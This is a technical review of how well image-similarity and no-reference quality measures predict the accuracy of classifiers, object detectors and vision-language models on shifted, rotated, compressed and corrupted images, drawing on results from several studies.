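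3. They looked for the point on this scale at which a distortion becomes visible. Five observers saw an original together with a distorted copy and had to pick out the distorted one. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, and the threshold is the point where observers reach 75%. After 1,500 choices it came out at 0.44, give or take 0.05.
4. They read off the angle, shift or scale factor at which each measure reaches $D=0.44$.

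Separate experiments measured how large a shift, rotation or change of scale must be before people notice it in natural photographs. The table gives the thresholds for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

| Change | People | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (degrees of visual angle) | 0.23 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Rotation (degrees) | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
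| Enlargement (factor) | 1.03 | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.008 |

A shift of 0.23 degrees is about 2.4 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. All three measures reach the threshold well before people notice a rotation or an enlargement. DISTS comes closest to the human threshold for shifts, but the uncertainty of its value, 0.15, is larger than the value itself. Across the four collections, none of the six measures matched the human thresholds for every kind of change.

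The thresholds also depend heavily on the images. For handwritten digits from MNIST, SSIM's rotation threshold is 2.9 degrees, which is within the human range and about twenty times larger than for ImageNet photographs. Image size probably explains part of the difference. A one-degree rotation moves a pixel at the edge of a 56-pixel-wide digit image by half a pixel, and one at the edge of a 500-pixel-wide photograph by more than four pixels.

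In an easier test, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues checked only whether the measures rank the changes by sensitivity in the same order as people do, and none did. They defined sensitivity to a change as higher when the change is detected at a smaller pixel error. On ImageNet, people are most sensitive to scaling, followed by shifts, rotations, red–green lighting changes and yellow–blue lighting changes. SSIM and LPIPS are most sensitive to the yellow–blue changes, and DISTS is most sensitive to rotation.

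Part of the mismatch may come from the conversion, which assumes that 0.44 marks the limit of visibility for every kind of change. Sheikh and Bovik had found that the relation between score and rating can depend on the type of distortion. The more important limitation for an engineer is that the thresholds mark when a change becomes visible, which can be well before it makes a picture hard to recognise. People easily recognise a dog in a photograph tilted by 20 degrees, so a measure that matched human vision perfectly in this test could still reject harmless pictures.

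In *RAID-Database*, Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024) extended the work to clearly visible changes. They collected human responses to 864 rotated, shifted, scaled or noisy images. These responses measure how large a difference looks, not whether people still recognise the object.

### How much accuracy classifiers lose

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) tests four classifiers on altered versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Two are ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters over the image, and two are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered images and the losses, in percentage points, on the altered ones.

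| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rotation by 10° | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Rotation by 25° | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Rotation by 45° | 15.3 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| Rotation by 90° | 26.4 | 24.9 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
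| Shift by 25% of the width | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Enlargement to 1.2 times | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reduction to half size | 16.6 | 13.9 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| Left–right mirror image | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The larger shifts move part of the scene out of the frame, so some of the loss comes from missing content rather than the movement itself.

Maheshwari also added random noise, with a standard deviation of up to 51 on the 255-point brightness scale. ResNet-50 lost 23.2 points to this noise, more than to a 45-degree rotation, while ViT-L/16 lost 10.9 points, less than to the rotation. A full-reference score depends only on the images, so it ranks the noisy and rotated sets in the same order for every model, and that order must be wrong for either ResNet-50 or ViT-L/16.

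Small shifts change individual predictions but barely affect average accuracy. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed change too small to see fooled the networks of that time in 30% of cases. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer networks by moving the crop of a larger picture by one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the image and a new one entered, as when a camera turns slightly. For DINOv2, a network trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, a random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class in 2.4% of cases. Searching for the most damaging one-pixel shift raised this to about 6.5%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 5.5% and 13.6%.

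*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports more recent rotation results, though the networks date from before 2025. Its tests rotate each ImageNet photograph by a random angle within a given range, so the losses are not directly comparable with those for fixed angles.

| Network | Upright | Within ±15° | Within ±30° | Within ±60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.7% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
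| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 70.7% |

Over the widest range of rotations, DINOv2 lost 3.9 points of accuracy and ViT-B/16 lost 9.0. Modifying ViT-B/16's layers to respond more consistently to rotation, then training it further, raised its accuracy over that range from 72.7% to 77.6%. Such a modification doesn't change the rotated images' similarity scores, so a similarity threshold suited to the old version may be too strict for the new one.

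Shifts and rotations can also change the answers of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, moving the pixels pushed off one side to the other. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. Rotating the pictures by 30 degrees in either direction changed the answers for 15% and 16%, respectively. Newer models have since replaced both of these. Larger models are not always more stable. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answers at least as often as a 2-billion-parameter one under several kinds of alteration.

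A changed answer is not always a new error, because the first answer may have been wrong, or the correct answer may have changed. For example, rotating an image can change whether a squirrel is climbing up. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right on images where their answers stayed the same. An engineer could therefore predict errors on single images without a similarity score by shifting each image slightly and checking whether the model's answer changes.

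### False alarms and missed failures

A similarity threshold gives a false alarm when the score falls below it but the model is still right, and misses a failure when the score stays above it but the model is wrong.

SSIM's sensitivity to position mainly causes false alarms. In Wang and Simoncelli's test picture, SSIM was lower after a shift than after blurring, so any threshold that rejects the blurred version also rejects the shifted one. Yet the four classifiers in Maheshwari's test lost less than one point when the picture moved by a tenth of its width. CW-SSIM reduces these false alarms because it tolerates small shifts. On Wang and Simoncelli's picture, a CW-SSIM threshold of 0.8 would keep the shifted version and reject the blurred one.

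The same tolerance can make an engineer miss failures. The rotated version of that picture would also pass the 0.8 threshold, even if the classifier got it wrong. Failures caused by one-pixel shifts are even harder to catch. CW-SSIM should stay close to 1 for nearly all images after such a shift, leaving little variation to separate the few whose predicted label changes from the rest. SSIM varies more, but mainly with the amount of fine texture, and the textured images are not necessarily the ones the classifier gets wrong.

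CW-SSIM tolerates only small movements, so it can still give false alarms for large ones. Mirroring is an extreme case because it moves most of a scene's contents far from their original positions, unless the scene is nearly symmetrical. Both SSIM and CW-SSIM should drop sharply when that happens, but the four classifiers lost at most 0.2 points on mirrored photographs.

Measures that compare a network's internal activations, such as LPIPS, have the same problem, because a large change in activations apparently need not lead to a wrong answer. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared several networks' activations for upright and rotated images. The activations stayed similar up to about 30 degrees of rotation and then diverged, most steeply in DINOv2. But DINOv2 also lost the least accuracy of the three networks in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*. The two papers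 used different images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

An engineer who made the altered copies could avoid false alarms by undoing the shift or rotation before computing the score. However, the score would then be high at every angle and could not predict failures due to rotation. The angle itself is a better predictor of these failures, since all four of Maheshwari's classifiers lost more accuracy at each larger angle.

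### Networks with complex wavelets

An engineer could change the model to fit the measure better, instead of choosing a measure that fits the model. In *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) built complex wavelets into the first layer of convolutional networks to make them less sensitive to small shifts.

The first layer of such a network usually learns some striped filters during training. Their outputs are ordinary real numbers, which depend on where the stripes in the image lie under the filter. If the stripes have magnitude $|c|$ and phase $\varphi$, the output is

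$$|c|\cos\varphi$$

A shift by a quarter of a cycle can therefore change the output from $|c|$ to 0. The usual next step, max pooling, keeps the largest output in each small neighbourhood. This often makes up for the shift because a neighbouring filter position now lies on the crest of a stripe, but it works poorly for some stripe widths and directions. Leterme and colleagues replaced both steps with a complex filter and kept only the magnitude of its output:

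$$\sqrt{(|c|\cos\varphi)^2+(|c|\sin\varphi)^2}=|c|$$

The phase drops out, so a small shift leaves the result nearly unchanged.

This design was used for 32 of the 64 first-layer channels in AlexNet and 24 of 64 in ResNet-34. The experiments measured how often the predicted class changed when an ImageNet photograph moved by one to eight pixels, on a scale where the ordinary AlexNet scores 100. They also included blur pooling, an earlier method that smooths a layer's output before reducing its resolution.

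| Network and design | Rate of changed labels | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 100.0 | 45.3% |
| AlexNet, complex wavelets | 88.0 | 44.3% |
| AlexNet, blur pooling | 63.8 | 44.4% |
| AlexNet, both | 69.4 | 43.3% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 78.1 | 27.6% |
| ResNet-34, complex wavelets | 73.1 | 27.2% |
| ResNet-34, blur pooling | 61.2 | 26.7% |
| ResNet-34, both | 62.5 | 26.5% |

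An AlexNet with the same striped filters but ordinary max pooling scored 101.4, so the improvement to 88.0 comes from using the magnitude, not from the filters. Blur pooling made the labels much steadier than complex wavelets did. Combining the two gave the lowest error in both networks. Leterme and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail that wavelets keep and blurring removes.

These networks could respond to small shifts more as CW-SSIM does, because the new layer discards the common phase change that a small shift causes, which CW-SSIM also ignores. If CW-SSIM is high for a picture and its shifted copy, the later layers should receive nearly the same input from the wavelet channels for both, so the label is less likely to change. CW-SSIM would then miss fewer failures.

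The match is only partial, however, because CW-SSIM compares the phases of neighbouring coefficients with one another, while the new layer discards all phases. If the phases in a window change by different angles and the magnitudes stay the same, CW-SSIM falls but the layer's output does not change. A shift can also still change the outputs of the remaining first-layer channels and the later layers. Leterme and colleagues did not compare their networks' errors with CW-SSIM scores, so whether the two agree better remains to be tested.

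A network designed to be completely invariant to shifts can still fail on realistic ones. Shifman and Weiss tested a network whose output provably stays the same when pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When new pixels entered the image instead, a one-pixel shift could change the predicted class for 2.7% of images.

### Why a detector's output has to move

A classifier should give the same label after a shift, but a detector should report its boxes in new places. For an image $x$, a geometric change $T$ and a model $f$, the two requirements are

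$$f(Tx)=f(x)\quad\text{(invariance)},\qquad f(Tx)=T f(x)\quad\text{(equivariance)}$$

When an image is shifted, a detector should report the same classes, but the coordinates of its boxes should change with the shift. Steinhauser and colleagues' method compares a model's outputs on the original and altered images, so a tester who uses it must shift the detector's original boxes before comparing, just as she would shift annotated ones. Otherwise, a detector that keeps reporting the old positions would appear stable.

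Rotation is more difficult because most detectors report upright boxes. An oval object 100 pixels long and 40 high fits exactly in a 100×40 box. After the object is rotated by 30 degrees, the tightest upright box around it measures about 89×61 pixels. If the tester instead rotates the old box and draws an upright box around its corners, the result is about 107×85 pixels. A detector that returns the tightest box has an IoU of only 0.60 with this larger one. Its detection would pass the usual threshold of 0.5 but fail a stricter one of 0.75, even though the error is in the annotation. The tester can avoid this by rotating the object's outline and drawing a new upright box around it.

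Models that label every pixel of an image face the same requirement, and testers can rotate their output back without redrawing boxes. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* measured the mean IoU across classes for three such models, excluding pixels that the rotation had moved outside the image. Under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the score fell from 73.4% to 70.1% for a ViT-based model, from 89.6% to 88.1% for a DINOv2-based one, and from 65.3% to 61.2% for SegFormer, a network designed for this task.

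*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a much larger loss for 90-degree rotations than for shifts. The experimenters altered each image, computed DINOv2's activations, moved these back to their original positions and then assigned labels to the pixels. The average IoU was 0.762 for unaltered images, 0.760 after a shift and 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation. Misplaced labels cannot explain the drop, because the activations were realigned before labelling.

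## Compressed driving images and object detectors

Compression leaves every object in place, so it avoids the misalignment that makes SSIM a poor predictor for shifted and rotated images. A car's cameras produce more data than engineers can easily store or transmit, so carmakers want to know how far they can compress the images before the object detector gets worse. Experiments with compressed images have produced the highest correlations between similarity and detector performance, some above 0.9, but for single compressed images the best standard measures reach only 0.2 to 0.3.

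### Seventeen measures on compressed street scenes

The 2023 preprint *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection*, by Gummadi and colleagues, compared 17 full-reference and no-reference measures with the average precision (AP) of object detectors. Cabral, Santiago and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Image Quality Acquisition to Deep Object Detection Performance*, describe the preprint's images as a modified version of KITTI MoSeg, a public collection of street scenes recorded from a car, at several levels of compression. Several measures had a correlation with AP above 0.7. The correlation was above 0.9 for IW-SSIM and DSS, and above 0.97 for a version of BRISQUE retrained on compressed images. The preprint's abstract mentions PSNR, SSIM and these three measures but not CW-SSIM, so the results do not support a CW-SSIM threshold.

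Information-weighted SSIM (IW-SSIM) makes the same comparisons as SSIM, but at several image scales and with a weighted average over windows instead of a plain one. It gives more weight to windows with more visual information, which it estimates with a statistical model similar to the one in VIF. A clear sky therefore contributes little to the score, and a small bird in front of it contributes more than in SSIM. Gravel and leaves also get high weights, even when there is no object among them.

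DSS stands for DCT subband similarity. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes each 8×8 block of pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. JPEG uses the same transform and saves space by storing the strengths of these patterns less precisely, especially the fine ones. DSS compares how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block in the two images, and gives the broad patterns more weight. It may suit compressed images well because JPEG alters the same pattern strengths that DSS measures.

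BRISQUE, a no-reference measure, subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the local spread of brightness. In an undistorted photograph these values roughly follow a bell curve, and blur, noise and compression each change the curve's shape or the relation between neighbouring pixels. A regression fitted to human ratings turns these statistics into a score. Retraining BRISQUE refits the regression to new examples.

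Because retrained BRISQUE doesn't need the original image for comparison, an engineer could use it on frames recorded on the road. But if all its training images have the same kind of damage, it may learn only to recognise how strongly an image is compressed. An engineer who controls the car's compression already knows that from the settings. The score would be more useful for footage from an outside source whose settings are unknown.

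Gummadi and colleagues conclude that measures designed for human vision can help predict how much degradation a detector will tolerate. Bergstrom and Messinger (2024), in *Image quality and object detection performance*, are more cautious, citing evidence that image quality for people may differ from image quality for algorithms. A high correlation between these measures and detector performance also cannot settle the matter when only compression varies, because compression can lower both.

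### How one series of images inflates the correlation

Suppose an engineer compresses a set of street scenes at five strengths and runs the detector on each version. She also writes down the charge left in her laptop's battery, which drains as she works. Afterwards she repeats the test with blur. These are her results, with invented numbers:

| Strength | JPEG: SSIM | JPEG: battery | JPEG: AP | Blur: SSIM | Blur: AP |
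|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 95% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 88% | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 73% | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 65% | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

For JPEG, the Pearson correlation with AP is 0.99 for SSIM and 0.96 for the battery's charge, which is unrelated to the images but falls from row to row, as AP does. The Spearman correlation is exactly 1 for both, as it is for any two quantities that fall at every step.

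A correlation above 0.9 within one compression series shows only that the similarity score falls as compression grows stronger. If two measures both fall at every step, Pearson coefficients of 0.7 and 0.9 show only that the second has a more linear relationship with AP. It would be better to compare each measure with the compression setting. A measure is worth calculating if it predicts AP on new scenes better than the setting does.

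SSIM and AP also correlate almost perfectly in the engineer's blur results alone, with a Pearson coefficient above 0.99. But across all ten sets of images, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.29 and the Spearman correlation to 0.48. In her data, blur harms the detector much more than JPEG compression does at the same SSIM. If she used the JPEG results to set an SSIM threshold of 0.85, she would accept compressed images with an AP of at least 0.52, but also every blurred set, including the one with an AP of 0.10.

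Tests that mix several transformations are therefore more informative than a single compression series, even if their correlations are lower.

### Compressed and simulated versions of the same streets

Steinhauser and colleagues mixed three ways of altering images. They started from 2,126 images in five sequences of KITTI, the driving collection from which KITTI MoSeg derives, and made or obtained ten altered versions of each:

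- Five JPEG versions, with quality settings from 90 down to 5. On average these shrank the image data by a factor of 6 at the highest quality and 60 at the lowest.
- Three versions from VQGAN, a neural network that describes small patches of an image with entries from a learned list and then redraws the image from those entries. In the mildest version, each 4×4 patch, which takes 384 bits as ordinary colour pixels, becomes one 13-bit entry. The data therefore shrink by a factor of about 30, and in the strongest version by a factor of 439.
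- Two simulated versions, Virtual KITTI 1 and 2, which recreate the same streets and camera paths in a video-game engine.

The detector was YOLO11m, a widely used network that finds all objects in a single pass. A second network, Mask2Former, performed semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Steinhauser and colleagues used both networks without retraining them on the altered images. The table gives the correlations for some of the ten measures. Mean IoU here is the overlap between the areas that the network assigns to each class.

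| Measure | Detection: mAP | Detection: mAP for small objects | Detection: F1 score | Segmentation: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | −0.74 | −0.55 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Mutual information | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| SSIM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| PSNR | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Entropy | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of image features, and mutual information measures how well the pixel values of one image predict those of the other. LPIPS has the strongest correlation in every column of the table, though its lead over cosine similarity is small for detection. According to Steinhauser and colleagues, earlier studies of JPEG compression had identified SSIM as a suitable measure. SSIM ranks behind LPIPS and two other measures in this table, which also covers simulation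 and neural compression.

The correlation also depends on how one scores the detector. LPIPS predicts the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, much less well than it predicts mAP. It also predicts mAP less well for small objects. In a street scene these include distant pedestrians, so the figure of 0.74 is not a reliable guide for an engineer who is mainly worried about missing them.

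LPIPS gave similar scores to images with the same alteration and clearly different scores to images with different alterations. Steinhauser and colleagues count this as a strength, and it does help distinguish JPEG compression at quality 15 from a simulated street. But if LPIPS hardly varies among the 2,126 images with the same alteration, it cannot explain why the detector works on some of them and fails on others. Much of its correlation with detector performance probably comes from differences between the alterations.

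### Consistency is not correctness

Steinhauser and colleagues scored the networks on how consistent their output on altered images was with their output on the originals, because they wanted to know whether a driving system behaves the same in tests on altered images as it does on real ones. If the detector mistakes a bush for a car in the original, it should make the same mistake in the altered copy.

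This choice can make an improvement count as a loss. Suppose a street contains two cars and a bush. In the original image, the detector finds the first car, misses the second and reports the bush as a car. In the compressed copy, it reports only the two cars.

| Output on the compressed copy, compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The real objects | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| The output on the original | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

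The detector's precision and recall have both risen from 0.5 to 1 when measured against the real objects, but both have fallen from 1 to 0.5 when measured against its earlier output. If the detector had repeated its two earlier answers exactly, it would have scored 1 for consistency while still missing a car.

The two ways of scoring probably agree in most cases under strong compression, because a detector that loses many objects becomes both less consistent and less correct. They are more likely to differ under mild compression, which is where an engineer would want to set a limit.

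Scoring by consistency may also raise the correlation, because similarity and consistency both measure distance from the unaltered image, similarity in the image itself and consistency in the network's output. The unaltered image has perfect scores on both by definition, and any change can only lower them. If detections were scored against annotated objects instead, a few images in which compression happens to help the detector would weaken the correlation.

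Steinhauser and colleagues call an altered image valid only if the network performs exactly as it does on the original. None of the ten alterations met this standard, not even JPEG at quality 90. The definition is therefore too strict for choosing a compression level, and the researchers suggest adding confidence intervals to it.

### JPEG, blur and noise together

Jian, Ren and Cheng (2025), in *A Copula-based Semantics-Structure Minimization Framework for QoS Guaranteed Wireless Communications*, tested similarity measures on everyday photographs instead of street scenes. They made 15 distorted sets of the validation images from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, using JPEG compression, blur and noise. For each set, they calculated the mAP of the detector YOLOv8n and the average distortion according to several measures. The Spearman correlation with mAP was −0.961 for LPIPS,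 0.782 for SSIM and 0.750 for PSNR.

Their own measure, $D_{pc}$, reached −0.896. It first replaces every pixel's brightness with its rank among all the pixels in the image. It then takes pairs of pixels separated by a fixed step $\delta$, such as one pixel to the right, and counts how often each combination of ranks occurs. The resulting table of frequencies, $C_\delta$, is an estimate of what statisticians call a copula. The measure compares the tables of the two images and averages over several steps:

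$$D_{pc}(I,\hat I)=\frac{1}{|\Delta|}\sum_{\delta\in\Delta}\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}\big(C_\delta(I),\,C_\delta(\hat I)\big)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of steps and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical tables and increases as the tables become more different. Brightening an image does not change the order of its pixels, so $D_{pc}$ stays at 0.

To see what the correlations mean, one can work backwards from Spearman's formula. If $d$ is the difference between a set's rank by similarity and its rank by mAP, then for 15 sets

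$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{15\,(15^2-1)}=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{560}$$

ignoring the sign for distances. LPIPS's 0.961 corresponds to a sum of 22, so a typical set was about 1.2 places out of order. For SSIM the sum is 122 and the typical error is 2.9 places.

SSIM's 0.782 may look respectable, but a measure can reach that level without being able to compare different distortions at all. Suppose each distortion comes in five strengths, and a measure puts the strengths of each distortion in the right order but merges the three lists at random. The $k$-th mildest set of a list then has an average rank of $16k/6$ among all 15, which gives 2.7, 5.3, 8, 10.7 and 13.3. The expected correlation with mAP is the variance of these average ranks divided by the variance of the numbers 1 to 15:

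$$\rho_{\text{expected}}=\frac{14.2}{18.7}=0.76$$

SSIM and PSNR scored about as well as this random merging. LPIPS did much better, which suggests that it also helped to rank JPEG, blur and noise by how much they harm the detector. Among the detector experiments, this result best supports the claim that similarity can compare transformations, although it comes from one small detector and only 15 points.

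Jian and colleagues nevertheless prefer $D_{pc}$ to LPIPS because LPIPS changes when an image only gets brighter. When they added 80 to the brightness of every pixel, LPIPS rose to 0.069 and SSIM fell to 0.84. A gamma change, which adjusts brightness nonlinearly but keeps the pixels in the same order from dark to light, lowered SSIM to 0.72, below its score of 0.82 for strong JPEG compression. LPIPS still separated the two clearly, at 0.060 for the gamma change and 0.287 for the compression.

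The objection to LPIPS depends on brightness changes being harmless, but Jian and colleagues did not measure the detector's mAP on brightened images. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, adding 80 turns every pixel above 175 pure white. A pale van in front of a bright sky could disappear, and a measure that ignored the brightness change would not predict the detector's failure to find it.

### From sets of images to single images

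The correlations are lower when each image is counted separately. In *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment*, Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues (2024) applied almost 40 measures, including SSIM, DSS and BRISQUE, to every compressed image in their collections. For general object detection, they used 3,125 COCO photographs, 20 compressed versions of each, five image and video codecs (methods of compressing and restoring images), and the detector YOLOv5s. The best measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with detection performance. For detecting faces and licence plates, the highest correlation was 0.33.

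DSS was thus above 0.9 in one study and no higher than about 0.3 in another. Different detectors and codecs may explain part of the gap, but averaging alone could produce a gap of this size. In a simple model, image $i$ at compression level $k$ has a similarity score of $a_k+u_i$, and the detector's performance on it is $b_k+v_i$. The terms $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the effects of compression. The terms $u_i$ and $v_i$ are peculiar to the image, such as the amount of texture and the size of the objects, and in this model they are unrelated to each other. If the engineer averages over the same images at every level, the averages of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are constant and do not affect the correlation. For single images they remain, and the correlation becomes

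$$r_{\text{image}}=\frac{r_{\text{group}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}\right)}}$$

If differences between images contribute three times as much variance as compression does to both image similarity and detector performance, a group-level correlation of 1 falls to 0.25 for single images.

Dremin and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the damage from an original and its compressed copy. They tried three definitions of detection performance:

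1. The average IoU over all objects in an image, with 0 for a missed object. The trained network's correlation with this was only 0.29 to 0.37, little better than that of the standard measures.
2. The IoU of one object, predicted from a cut-out around it. This raised the correlation to between 0.5 and 0.6.
3. The drop in that object's IoU between the original and the compressed image. For this the correlation was between 0.8 and 0.9.

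The third definition removes differences between objects that compression did not cause. Suppose compression lowers the IoU of a nearby car from 0.85 to 0.60 and that of a distant pedestrian from 0.55 to 0.50. The pedestrian has the lower IoU in the compressed image, but the car has lost five times as much. Scoring cut-outs of the objects also excludes trees, asphalt and pavements, which can dominate a whole-image score. But cutting out objects requires knowing where they are, which is easy with annotated test images and much harder on the road.

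Even this trained measure transferred poorly to other detectors. Dremin and colleagues found that the IoU drops of different detectors correlate only weakly, so the same compression harms different objects depending on the detector. A score calculated from the images alone, such as SSIM or LPIPS, cannot fit every detector, as with Maheshwari's noisy and rotated photographs.

### Choosing a compression level

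An engineer with a known camera and detector can still use similarity to decide how strongly to compress images. She compresses annotated frames from that camera with one codec at several settings, and records the detector's AP and the average similarity at each setting. Her limit is the average similarity at the strongest compression that keeps the drop in AP acceptable. She still has to check that limit on frames she did not use to set it.

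The similarity score is still useful after she has chosen a codec setting, because a fixed setting does not affect all scenes equally, and she may later adjust other settings or add night footage from the same camera. If the average similarity of the new footage falls below her limit, she has a reason to rerun the detector on annotated samples. The average over many frames is more useful here than the score of any one frame because the correlations for single images are weak.

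A score can also save time when there are many settings to choose from. The video codec x264 has almost 50, and Dremin and colleagues cite an estimate that trying all combinations would take centuries, even without running a neural network on the results. A measure that needs little computation could narrow the choice to a few candidates, which the engineer then tests with the detector. The measures Dremin and colleagues trained need three to five times less computation than the detectors whose performance they predict. The saving is likely to be smaller when LPIPS is used with a large network.

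Retraining the detector can change how much compression it tolerates. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception* (Sakthi, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning a model for VVC, a newer video codec, raised its weighted average precision by 3.68% compared with training on uncompressed images. The engineer has to repeat the detector test after retraining to learn whether she can compress the images more.

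A limit set using clean footage may also allow too much compression when something else damages the image. Baris, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction and Video*, combined video compression with noise that imitates an obstructed lens. Training on compressed and noisy images improved detection by up to 35%. But when the noise affected more than 80% of the pixels, performance fell by up to 90% even after retraining.

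Some causes of detection failure do not lower image quality. Cabral and colleagues studied smartphone photographs of damaged circuit boards and found that holding the phone more than 20 centimetres from the board reduced recall by 60%. Such a photograph can be sharp and free of noise, but the damage may appear too small for the detector to find. The same problem arises with distant pedestrians in images from a car's camera, where they may cover only a few pixels even before compression.

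## Corrupted ImageNet photographs and image classifiers

Image-quality measures that don't require the original image are poor predictors of which corrupted photographs a classifier will get wrong. Drenkow and Unberath scored 3.75 million corrupted photographs with four such measures and tested how well the scores predicted the errors of three classifiers. None of the twelve combinations of measure and classifier had an AUC above 0.60. The confidence of a second network trained on the same task predicted the errors much better.

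### ImageNet-C

The photographs come from ImageNet-C, a test collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, for a total of 75 test conditions.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, as in dim light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise |
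| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion; zoom, as when a camera moves quickly towards an object |
| Weather | Snow; frost on the lens; fog; brightness |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic deformation, which stretches or contracts small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each photograph a different fog pattern because real fog varies even at the same density. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. They want researchers to test networks on the collection but not train on it.

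The five severities are steps within one corruption and not a common scale. Fog, for instance, often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does. To average over corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet on the same images:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong labels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. In their 2019 comparison, ResNet-50's error rate on corrupted photographs averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy to corruption.

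SqueezeNet, a small network, had an error rate of 41.8% on uncorrupted images, nearly the same as AlexNet's. It made 34% more errors than AlexNet under JPEG compression and 3% fewer under fog. One SSIM threshold cannot suit both networks, as with Maheshwari's noisy and rotated photographs.

### Four quality measures, three classifiers

Drenkow and Unberath tested two convolutional networks, ResNet34 and the newer ConvNext-B, and one vision transformer, Swin-B. Their two simpler quality measures are total variation, which adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and BRISQUE, the statistical measure from the compression experiments, used here without retraining. The other two use neural networks. ARNIQA uses one trained to recognise kinds of distortion. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, to compare each picture with phrases such as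 "good photo" and "bad photo".

For the group-level correlation, Drenkow and Unberath compared average score and average accuracy across the 75 conditions. For single images, they used logistic regression to turn a score into a probability that the classifier is right. They fitted the regression on 80% of the photographs and calculated the AUC on the remaining 20%.

| Measure | ConvNext-B: Spearman | ConvNext-B: AUC | ResNet34: Spearman | ResNet34: AUC | Swin-B: Spearman | Swin-B: AUC |
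|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.378 | 0.567 | 0.429 | 0.599 | 0.410 | 0.571 |
| BRISQUE | 0.374 | 0.568 | 0.254 | 0.552 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| ARNIQA | 0.127 | 0.517 | 0.007 | 0.499 | 0.098 | 0.510 |
| Total variation | 0.151 | 0.477 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.123 | 0.485 |

The correlations are uncertain because each is calculated from only 75 points. For CLIP-IQA with ConvNext-B, the correlation is 0.378, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.21. Drenkow and Unberath also report only the size of each correlation, not its sign.

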